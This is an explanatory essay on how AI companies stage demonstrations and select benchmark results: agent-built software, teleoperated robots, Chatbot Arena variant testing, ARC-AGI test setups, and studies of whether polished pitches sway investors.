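Liquid AI kept its subscription anyway. Four months later the same engineer had learned to break large problems into smaller ones first and to expect Devin to do 30% to 50% of a job (tuliren (2025), in *Thoughts on Devin after four months*). So Devin was useful to a programmer who knew its limits, but it seldom took a job and finished it, as the launch had suggested it would.

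### Cursor's browser

The next dispute was about a much larger project. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, published an account of running hundreds of agents at once on a single piece of software. Willison (2026) explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that some agents planned, others wrote the code, and a "judge" agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Together the agents wrote over a million lines of code.

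Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that AI agents had built a web browser called FastRender in a week of uninterrupted work without human intervention, and that it "kind of works". The post got more than 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

Two days after Cursor published its account, a pseudonymous programmer objected in a post titled *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026). Browsers are among the most complicated programs that people use every day, so the claim that agents built one is impressive, but much less so if the browser can't open ordinary websites. The number of lines of code doesn't show whether it can, because agents can produce a lot of code that does little.

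"Kind of works" was honest, and more of a warning than Google or Apple put in their videos, but it was vague enough to cover almost any result. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, partly settled how well FastRender worked by trying it and publishing screenshots. He then interviewed the engineer behind it about what it could do (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). By then the argument was about how good the browser was, and readers could look for themselves.

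The critic then tried the same thing on a smaller scale, working alone with one agent. In three days they produced a basic browser that could display web pages, using 20,000 lines of code compared with FastRender's roughly 1.6 million. Willison (2026) installed it, opened his own blog in it, and called it "really impressive" in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*.

The critic's experiment supports Cursor's general claim, since agents could evidently write a simple browser. But a person with a single agent built one with about one-eightieth of the code, so Cursor's browser was poor evidence that the job needed a swarm. It was still some evidence that agents could work for a week without supervision. The critic's experiment did not test this, because a human steered the agent throughout.

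Coding agents have improved greatly since both disputes. By late 2026 they often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Cognition now publishes a benchmark, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), that grades an agent's changes by whether the software's maintainers would accept them. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on this benchmark. The tasks are different, so that score can't be compared directly with Devin's three in 20, but the early trials of Devin are clearly out of date as a guide to what agents can do.

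### Robots with hidden operators

Hidden help in a software demo usually comes before the recording, through the prompts or the choice of task, while a person with a controller can secretly help a robot during the demo.

At an October 2024 event near Los Angeles for its planned robotaxi, Tesla had its Optimus humanoid robots walk among the guests, serve drinks and chat. Bloomberg reported a few days later that employees had operated them remotely for much of this, although the robots could walk without outside control. Some guests had already found out at the event by asking, and one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it.

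The robots' bodies were real, and getting a machine to pour drinks in a crowd without knocking anyone over takes considerable engineering, even with a human operator. The conversation misled people because, by 2024, AI systems could hold a fluent spoken conversation. A few years earlier, guests would have immediately suspected a hidden human if a robot had joked with them.

Tesla had already had a warning in January 2024, when Elon Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt and viewers noticed an operator's hand moving at the edge of the frame. Musk then added that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. The correction gave viewers the information they needed, but only after they had spotted the hand, and guests at a party have no video frame to check for an operator.

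Other robot makers have used remote operation openly. When 1X, a Norwegian-American company, began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, it told buyers that an employee could remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned. 1X had also stated in the title of a February 2024 video that everything in it was autonomous and shown at normal speed.

Such labels rule out remote operation and sped-up footage, but they don't rule out rehearsal, choosing among several takes, or having an operator standing by to step in.

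## How do AI companies choose which benchmark results to show?

AI companies usually launch a new model with both a video and a chart of benchmark scores. The chart looks like stronger evidence than the video because a benchmark may contain hundreds of tasks, and the score reflects failures as well as successes. But the company chooses which benchmarks to include, which variant of its model to score, which test setup to use, and which rivals to show under which conditions. These choices can produce a very flattering chart even if no one makes up a number.

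### Choosing the benchmarks

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, charts five benchmarks near the top, and Astra beat every other company's model on all five. The tables further down are less one-sided. They compare Astra with at least one outside model on 27 measures, and Astra led on 21, tied on one and trailed on five. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many academic subjects, it scored 57.2% while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

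If OpenAI had picked its five charts at random from those 27 measures, Astra would have led on all five about a quarter of the time. The charts alone are therefore weak evidence of selection, and OpenAI did publish the five unfavourable results. Readers can't do this calculation for benchmarks that are missing altogether. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no result for GDPval, its own benchmark of paid work. The wary buyer in Milgrom's model would assume the missing score was bad, but OpenAI may not have run the test.

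Companies also have good reasons to drop benchmarks. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes how OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, in February 2026. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Some models could also reproduce the official solutions from memory.

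In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much a company could gain by choosing benchmarks carefully. They studied methods that predict the next values in a series, such as monthly sales. They ran 13 methods on about as many datasets, which can be combined into more than 700 sets of four, and checked whether each method would look best on at least one of those sets.

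| Datasets reported | Methods that could look best | Methods that could look like one of the top three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| 4 | 6 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| 6 | (no figure given) | 10 of 13 |

Informer ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet a researcher could still have presented it as the best of the 13 methods by choosing five datasets. Papers in this field typically use three to six. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as the best by about 40%.

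*The UCR Time Series Archive (2018)* illustrates selective reporting with an obviously bad method that discards the first quarter of every series before comparing them. The example reports results only for twenty datasets, chosen because the method beat the standard one on them.

These results show how much better a determined researcher could make a model look by choosing which results to show, but Roque and colleagues did not measure how many researchers do this on purpose. It is probably harder to do with language models, because a model that is good at one kind of task tends to be good at others. But the leading models' scores are often very close. Astra led the best outside model by less than one percentage point on three of the 27 measures, so a few substitutions can easily change which company seems to be ahead.

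A company can also fund the development of a benchmark on which it later reports results. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which other models scored under 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark's development, and that Epoch AI, the research group that curated it, had not disclosed this until the day of the announcement. People who assumed FrontierMath was independent of OpenAI would have wanted to know about the funding, though it doesn't show that the score was wrong.

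### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A company finishing a new model usually has several variants, trained in slightly different ways, and has to decide which to release. In the past, some companies used Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, to help them choose. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, called it one of the most influential leaderboards for language models and said that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

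On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts these votes, which it calls battles, into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players who haven't all met. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

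A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the live site to look for models that companies were testing under anonymous names before release. They found 27 such variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none.

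The companies did not have to publish the results of these private tests, so a company could try many variants and reveal only the one it put on the public leaderboard. This is the same kind of selection as a film crew choosing a successful take, except that the company chooses the highest of several scores.

### The best of 27 equal variants

Suppose all 27 variants are equally good. Their ratings will still differ, because each one depends on which visitors happened to vote and what they happened to ask. The standard error is the typical size of this luck. If the luck follows a bell curve, any one variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above its true level. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one of them does so is

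1 − 0.977²⁷ ≈ 0.47

or nearly even. On average, the best of the 27 will score almost exactly two standard errors too high.

If each vote is like a coin toss between two evenly matched models, the standard error of the share of votes won is 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 votes. One percentage point corresponds to about seven rating points in a close contest, so the standard error of the rating is about 11 points. After 3,000 votes, it falls to about six.

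| Equally good variants tested | Average luck of the best one, in standard errors | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 | 14 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. The part of the score that comes from luck also shrinks if people keep voting after the release, because the company didn't use the new votes to choose a variant. A bonus of 22 points from 1,000 votes falls to about 5 after 3,000 more votes. By then, the company has already had its launch and the news coverage that came with it.

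### A hundred points or eleven?

Singh and colleagues put the advantage much higher. In the summary of their findings, they report that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points in a simulation. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. The two figures can't come from the same assumptions, because more variants should give a larger gain.

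The simulation starts with a family of variants whose average rating is 1,200, and the gain depends almost entirely on how far apart their ratings are. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the standard deviation must be about 65 points for the best of ten variants to be 100 points above average, and about 27 points for the best of 20 to be 50 points above average.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. It calculated that a company would gain only about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and that fresh votes would then reduce the gain to zero. It argued that any larger gain has to come from a better model.

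Their estimate is close to the 14 points in the table above, so it seems to cover only luck, while the simulation also allows for real differences between variants. The two sides were therefore partly answering different questions, and a complete answer would need data on how much real variants differ.

Singh and colleagues collected a little of that data by submitting models to the live leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a small model without telling the operators, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The operators replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped. Identical copies would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But a company that picked the higher-scoring copy would still have gained several places by luck.

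The researchers also entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. A gap of 38 points is harder to explain by chance. Singh and colleagues describe these scores as the extremes of what they observed, so the usual gap may be smaller. Two pairs of models aren't enough to show what Meta gained from 27 variants, and nobody outside Meta and the leaderboard's operators has seen those variants' scores.

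Many of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. They said Cohere had never tested models privately there before this study. The leaderboard's operators said they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. They also denied favouring large companies, saying that their rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit several.

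The operators nevertheless said they would state explicitly that every provider is allowed to test several variants. If a company had tested more than ten in parallel, they would label the released model's score "provisional" until it had received 2,000 new votes. This would remove most of the effect of luck on the score, but it would not show readers how the other variants had scored.

### When is it fair to pick the winner?

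A company does nothing wrong by testing several variants and releasing the best one. Suppose the true ratings of Meta's 27 variants had varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant had received 1,000 votes. The highest scorer would be about 46 points above average, with roughly 35 of those points reflecting a real difference and 11 due to luck.

Customers get the 35 points if the company releases that variant, but not if it publishes the winning score and releases an average variant.

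Even if a company releases the model that won its private tests, that model may be mainly good at winning votes. Private testing also gives the company real users' requests to train on. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts resembling those on the leaderboard. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture, the model won 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objected that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The result still suggests that a company can train for this kind of contest.

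### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported a Chatbot Arena rating of 1,417 for one of the models, Maverick, which put it in second place. According to the small print, Meta got that score with an "experimental chat version" that it had optimised for conversation. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different variant, which ranked 32nd when it was added to the leaderboard.

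Meta said it experimented with all kinds of custom variants and denied having trained its models on benchmark questions. The leaderboard's operators updated their rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. BusinessGhana carried a report that month that Meta had admitted promoting scores from a version developers couldn't get, but Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Both accounts can be true if Meta accepted that the variants differed but didn't think it had cheated.

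This case is milder because readers could see in the small print that the variants differed. But they would hardly have guessed that the difference amounted to 30 places.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit," according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

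A chart that combines the best benchmark results from several variants of a model can describe a model that doesn't exist. If one variant scores 90 on coding and 60 on conversation, and another scores 70 and 85, the chart shows 90 and 85, but customers can't get both scores from either variant.

LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "was really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, and that many people had left. He didn't say whether Zuckerberg was upset because the scores had misled him too or because of the public embarrassment.

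His account deserves some caution. He had said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have learned about the scores second-hand. He also considers such models a dead end and was leaving to start a company that would take another approach. Still, he was a senior insider admitting something that reflected badly on his own employer, and the gap between second and 32nd place supports at least part of what he said.

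### One model, two scores

A model's score can change a great deal even when the model stays the same. The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks run by the ARC Prize Foundation. *ARC Prize 2025 (2026)* explains that the foundation reports leading scores only on tasks it keeps secret, so that companies can't train on them. In ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, the model has to work out the rules and goal of simple games without instructions. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

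In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted both figures from the ARC Prize Foundation in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* had given a more detailed comparison two months earlier. Companies let customers choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers, and the foundation ran Astra at six levels of reasoning in each setup.

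| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two setups differ mainly in what information the model retains. In the standard setup, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. In the adapted one, it also kept its private reasoning from earlier requests, and the software summarised long conversations to fit them in the model's memory. The best run in the adapted setup also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

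OpenAI had already argued for the adapted setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet scored only 7.8% on these games. OpenAI's researchers found that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its recent moves but not the plan behind them. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

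When OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. A strong argument for the adapted setup is that customers use these models with the settings on, so a score measured without them is a poor guide to what those customers will get.

ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons fair, and because the foundation thinks a truly general AI should manage the games under those conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

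The adapted score matters most to a business that has already decided to use OpenAI's software. Someone comparing companies needs scores from either the standard setup for all of them or a suitable adapted setup for each. Adapted scores may soon be of little use for such comparisons because they are so close to the maximum. On the foundation's *Results* page, which doesn't separate the two setups, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 99.09% by mid-November 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 97.72%.

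It is also hard to say how much help a setup can give before the score no longer measures the model alone. OpenAI's two settings are general and available to any developer. The foundation also ran Astra in a more elaborate setup where it could write and run its own programs, and it built maze solvers and search tools for particular games. The people in the human baseline had no such tools, so the foundation treats Astra's results in this setup as the combined performance of the model and its software.

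Both the test setup and the model variant changed between the preview and release of OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark within a set computing budget, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. The variant available to customers from April 2025 scored 53% at medium effort. The 87.5% score came from a model customers couldn't buy, running on a computing budget they probably wouldn't have paid for.

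A company can also choose among settings, just as it chooses among variants. OpenAI wrote under the Astra tables that its scores "are the maximum at any effort". The draft it sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches the foundation's result at maximum effort. The published announcement gave 99.9%, which matches the result at high effort. This choice changed the score by only 1.3 points, but it would matter much more on a benchmark where results vary widely between effort levels.

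### Comparing Astra with its rivals

OpenAI's launch table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra's score came from the adapted setup, while the other two came from the standard one. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it had changed two settings for Astra, but readers could easily miss that the other models were tested without those changes.

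Many did. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had repeated 99.9% against 7.8% without a warning. "Harness" is the industry's word for the software around a model. The fair comparison between the two OpenAI models is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement.

The comparison with Opus 5 is less reliable. In the standard setup, Astra's lead shrinks from about 70 points to about 32. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, tried Opus 5 with its own setup and reported 99.95%, which would eliminate Astra's lead. This isn't a fair comparison either, because Strands was advertising its software and its setup differs from OpenAI's. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that Opus 5 was anywhere near as far behind as the launch table suggested.

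Other footnotes to the announcement show how many decisions go into a single row:

- On ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws, OpenAI removed a six-hour time limit for its own models. It said this made little difference.
- On the same benchmark, it gave Anthropic the benefit of a version of Fable with fewer safeguards.
- On FrontierCode, it gave Astra extra instructions about writing clean code, similar to those in its coding product. It did not say whether rival models had received anything like them.
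- On a health benchmark, it ran Anthropic's models itself. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, it used Opus 5 instead.

OpenAI disclosed all of these decisions, and some of them helped its rivals. It also called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" (an aligned model does what people intend), but only one of the six rows in its alignment table includes a score for another company's model.

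Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had also altered the results on five measures within hours of the launch. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest part of FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% and later rose to 83%. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes misleading claims about its own abilities) went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. Two of Anthropic's scores on the health benchmark improved.

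An OpenAI spokesperson said scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs, and that the company had made fixes so users could make meaningful comparisons. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means re-running evaluations under different conditions to get higher scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because the details of a test often keep changing until just before a launch.

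The published FrontierMath scores are all consistent with a test of 41 problems, on which Fable 5.1 would have solved 36, then 32, then 34. The fall of nearly ten percentage points would then be a difference of four problems, which chance could easily produce between two runs. That supports OpenAI's point about noise. It also means that anyone who ran such a test several times could choose from a wide range of scores without falsifying any.

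Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for the hallucination rate, because the technical report on Astra did not give the number of questions. If there were 200, two runs could easily give 4.2% and 2%. If there were 2,000, chance would almost never produce a gap that large, and OpenAI must have changed something about the model or the test.

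## Do demonstrations change which projects get funded?

Critics of staged demonstrations often claim both that a good demonstration brings in money and that the money then goes to worse projects. The first claim can be true without the second. If companies with better technology also put on better demonstrations, investors who follow the demonstrations will choose well.

The first claim is fairly easy to check by comparing who performed well with who got funded. The second takes years to check because it depends on how the companies turn out. Even then, nobody finds out what the rejected companies would have done with the money.

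### A thousand pitch videos

Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, tried to test both claims on pitches, which are similar to demonstrations. They collected 1,139 videos that founders had made to apply to five American accelerators, including Y Combinator and Techstars. An accelerator gives young companies training, contacts and a small fixed sum, in this case $20,000 to $150,000. In the typical video, which lasted just over a minute, the founders introduced themselves and their idea.

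Software rated the speakers' choice of words, the emotion in their voices, and their faces (ten times a second). Hu and Ma combined these ratings into one score for how positive a pitch was. When people compared pairs of videos, they agreed with the software 89.5% of the time about which was more positive. The score mostly reflects tone of voice. Its correlation is 0.91 with vocal energy and only 0.08 with smiling.

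Accelerators funded 12.3% of the most positive fifth of pitches and 6.1% of the least positive fifth. Hu and Ma also checked how startups that had received early funding by 2017 were doing in July 2019. The table compares an average pitch with one that is a standard deviation more positive, which would make it more positive than about five in six of the others.

| Outcome | Difference for the more positive pitch | Startups in the comparison |
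| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerator funded it | 3 percentage points more likely (the average was 8.5%) | 1,139 |
| Later raised venture capital | 8.9 points less likely | 132 |
| Website still working | 4.3 points less likely | 174 |
| Number of employees | About 15% fewer | 150 |

The funding result barely changed when Hu and Ma accounted for the founders' education and experience. Unmeasured differences, such as founders with better ideas sounding happier about them, would have to matter between 1.7 and 6 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result, depending on the assumptions. The livelier startups also did worse later, when they should have done better if their founders sounded happier because of better ideas.

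This doesn't show that enthusiasm harms a company. Hu and Ma think investors set a lower bar for enthusiastic founders. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all founders are enthusiastic and half are not, and that startup quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. If investors fund enthusiastic founders above 60 and the others above 80, the funded startups will average 80 in the enthusiastic group and 90 in the other. A single bar at 70 would fund the same number of startups, with an average quality of 85. With two bars, the average is 83.3, so some money goes to worse projects, but the loss is much smaller than the ten-point gap between the groups suggests.

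Sounding less positive also seemed to reduce the chance of funding about nine times as much for all-women teams as for teams of men. There were 310 all-women teams, so if accelerators funded them at the average rate, this estimate is based on fewer than 30 successes.

To find out why delivery mattered, Hu and Ma had 102 business students at Yale watch ten pitches each, choose which startups to invest in, and estimate each one's chance of survival. The students earned more course credit if they chose well. They estimated that startups with more positive pitches were 2 percentage points more likely to survive, but among startups that had actually raised money, those with more positive pitches were about 12 points less likely to survive.

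Hu and Ma attribute 82% of the students' bias to mistaken beliefs and the rest to a preference for cheerful founders. The 82% comes from comparing the students with an investor who already knew how the startups had turned out. Accounting for what each student believed reduces the effect of positivity from 12.5 points to 6.7, so by this simpler measure beliefs explain slightly less than half of the effect.

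The second claim therefore has some support, but from small samples. Venture investors make much of their money from a few enormous successes, which were too rare among these startups to study well. Founders in these videos mostly talk, and Hu and Ma measured how they sounded without checking whether anyone had a working product.

### Why a prototype can be better evidence than a pitch

In *The Fundraising of AI Startups*, Zhu and Motohashi (2024) studied 396 American AI startups that were founded between 2010 and 2017 and had raised a Series A, usually a startup's first large round from venture investors. They searched old copies of the startups' websites for words such as "platform", "API" and "demo", and counted a startup as having a prototype if any of these words appeared before the round. By that measure, 48% had one.

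The startups took 50 months on average to reach their Series A. Those with prototypes reached it about four and a half months sooner, after accounting for differences such as age, industry and founders' experience. In a second statistical model, the difference was only 3.5%, or under two months. Prototypes made no detectable difference to how much money the startups raised.

Prototypes seemed to help most when the technology was hard to judge. Startups with very technical websites generally took longer to raise money, but those with a prototype had almost no such delay.

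Zhu and Motohashi argue that prototypes attract customers, whose interest then reassures investors. They estimate that growth in website visits accounts for 73% of the time that prototypes save in reaching a Series A. But their measure of growth divides by the time between founding and the Series A. If two startups had the same pattern of rising and falling traffic, one that raised money after 30 months would score 2, while one that took 60 months would score 1. Part of the link between growth and faster funding therefore comes from how growth is calculated. A simpler comparison supports the argument better, since startups with prototypes had noticeably more monthly visitors leading up to the round.

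Every startup in the sample got funded, so these results concern how soon startups get funding, not which ones get it. A website can also mention a "platform" that nobody has built yet.

Investors should still learn more from a working prototype than from a lively pitch. Founders of good and bad companies can sound about equally enthusiastic, but a bad company will find it much harder to build something that works. Suppose an investor thinks a startup has a 20% chance of being sound. If 60% of sound startups and 50% of unsound ones have charismatic founders, a charismatic pitch should raise that estimate to 23%. If 60% of sound startups but only 10% of unsound ones can put a usable product online, finding such a product should raise it to 60%.

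Investors learn little from a prototype unless they can use it themselves. Theranos's investors saw a real machine but learned almost nothing from it, because the company controlled what went in and what came out. It is better still for the audience to set the task, as Bill Gates did when he challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass an advanced biology exam.

### Sixty Russian sentences

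On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists a computer translating Russian into English. The project began with Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute. He went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and came away convinced that the field needed a practical experiment. He was a friend of IBM's founder, Thomas J. Watson.

*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a Russian-to-English translation program with six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. An operator who knew no Russian gave it more than 60 sentences. Most were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced out of potatoes". The others covered subjects such as law, mathematics and military affairs.

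The Russian words for "coal" and "angle" share the stem *ugl-*. The dictionary listed both English words under that stem, with a code that made the computer check the next ending. The ending *-a* carried a code for "angle", and *-ya* a code for "coal". Other rules swapped two words, chose a preposition or left something out. The rules depended only on neighbouring items, and the program did not distinguish nouns from verbs. None of the sentences contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause.

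Hutchins asks whether the demonstration was a deception and answers differently for different sentences. The program did run, and with a larger dictionary it could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same kinds. The sentences on other subjects, which journalists preferred, relied on dictionary entries and codes that the team had written specially for the occasion.

Dostert was open about how limited the system was. He called it "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew, and said it could not yet translate a book. The newspapers reported the 250-word vocabulary but were still very optimistic. Plumb (1954) wrote in the New York Times article *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* that there were "no foreseeable limits" to how many words the device could store. Dostert himself forecast that computers might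 be translating in important fields within "five, perhaps three, years".

He also predicted that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Each rule would have to cover about 200 words on average, compared with about 42 in the demonstration. A larger vocabulary brings more words with several meanings, so expecting each rule to cover fewer words would have been more reasonable.

### Who paid for machine translation, and why they stopped

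Georgetown received no official funding for more than two years after its machine translation demonstration. In June 1956 it got a grant from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), paid through the National Science Foundation. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, puts the first payments at about $400,000 over three years and later ones at nearly $1.5 million. He thinks that attracting funds was probably Dostert's main aim and that the demonstration achieved it.

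Dostert had other advantages. American officials badly wanted to know what Soviet scientists were doing, and he had worked for the CIA's predecessor and was a good friend of the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. The grant also seemed at the time to be a response to Soviet interest in machine translation. A Soviet research director, Dimitrij Panov, had apparently seen a demonstration at IBM in early 1954, and by 1956 his institute had a small translation system of its own. The Georgetown demonstration may have attracted American funding partly by first impressing Soviet researchers.

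The new Georgetown team examined the 1954 program for a few months and then abandoned its approach, so the sponsors were paying for research that had little technical connection to the demonstration. Other research groups disliked the publicity and thought the demonstration premature, but none of them had anything ready to show, and nobody knows whether they would have used the money better.

In October 1963 the government agencies paying for this work asked the National Academy of Sciences for independent advice, and the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output, and the corrected translations took slightly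 longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. In a separate study of another system, people reading uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

ALPAC acknowledged that several experiments had produced excellent translations of simple or selected text, but called them "of no practical and limited theoretical significance". Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote that small-scale experiments had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

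The committee's case rested partly on the quality of the translations and partly on economics. It found no shortage of human translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The whole government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, so even a perfect machine could not have saved much. These would have been good reasons to spend less on machine translation even if the 1954 demonstration had never happened.

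ALPAC also unfairly compared later Georgetown translations, which needed editing, with those from 1954, which had not. Hutchins calls this comparison invalid because the team had designed the 1954 program around a small set of sentences. The demonstration had helped the field win funding, and ALPAC then used it as a standard that no general system could meet.

Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that some researchers, including the director of Georgetown's project, disagreed with the committee. ALPAC still wanted some research on computers and language to continue, and Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics at four or five centres. Hutchins (1996) notes that people often forget or misunderstand the report's contents.

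### Bard's telescope

Share prices are a quicker but much cruder guide to how investors react. On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, with an advertisement in which it answered a question about the James Webb Space Telescope. The answer incorrectly credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8% that day, cutting the company's value by about $100 billion.

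A market can apparently react strongly to one example, but Google's mistake may not have caused most of the fall in its shares. Microsoft had shown a chatbot version of its Bing search engine the day before, and Google's own event on the 8th gave investors few details. Within a week, the engineer Dmitri Brereton had found several errors in Microsoft's demonstration too, including misreported figures from a clothing company's financial report, but Microsoft's shares did not fall in the same way. Investors were probably already worried that Google was behind, and the mistake fitted that worry.

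The error in Google's advertisement for Bard gave investors some reason to think the company was in a hurry, since Google could have chosen any example and checked it first. The error was much weaker evidence of how often Bard was wrong. The fall in Alphabet's share price also did not decide whether Bard got funded, because Alphabet could easily pay for it out of its profits.

### Starsky's invisible work

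Starsky Robotics, a small self-driving truck company, depended on investors. Its trucks were meant to drive themselves on highways, with people operating them remotely at the start and end of each trip. In June 2019, one drove along a public highway in Florida with nobody on board. That November, a $20 million funding round fell through, and the company closed.

Starsky's co-founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote in a March 2020 essay, *The End of Starsky Robotics*, that his team had done little except safety work for almost two years before the Florida run. They documented how the system could fail, built a backup, and repeatedly tested the truck until something went wrong. Investors couldn't see this work, he said, and were more impressed by competitors whose trucks could sometimes change lanes or drive on ordinary streets, although making them do so reliably would take 10 to 1,000 times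 as much work.

This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which people shift their effort to whatever the person paying them can see. But Seltz-Axmacher was explaining why his own company failed, and excessive caution is a more flattering explanation than a weak business. He could not know exactly why each investor declined. He also cited a recession in trucking, waning enthusiasm for self-driving vehicles, and investors' dislike of Starsky's plan to operate trucks itself. Someone would have to compare safety work and fundraising across many such companies to separate these explanations.

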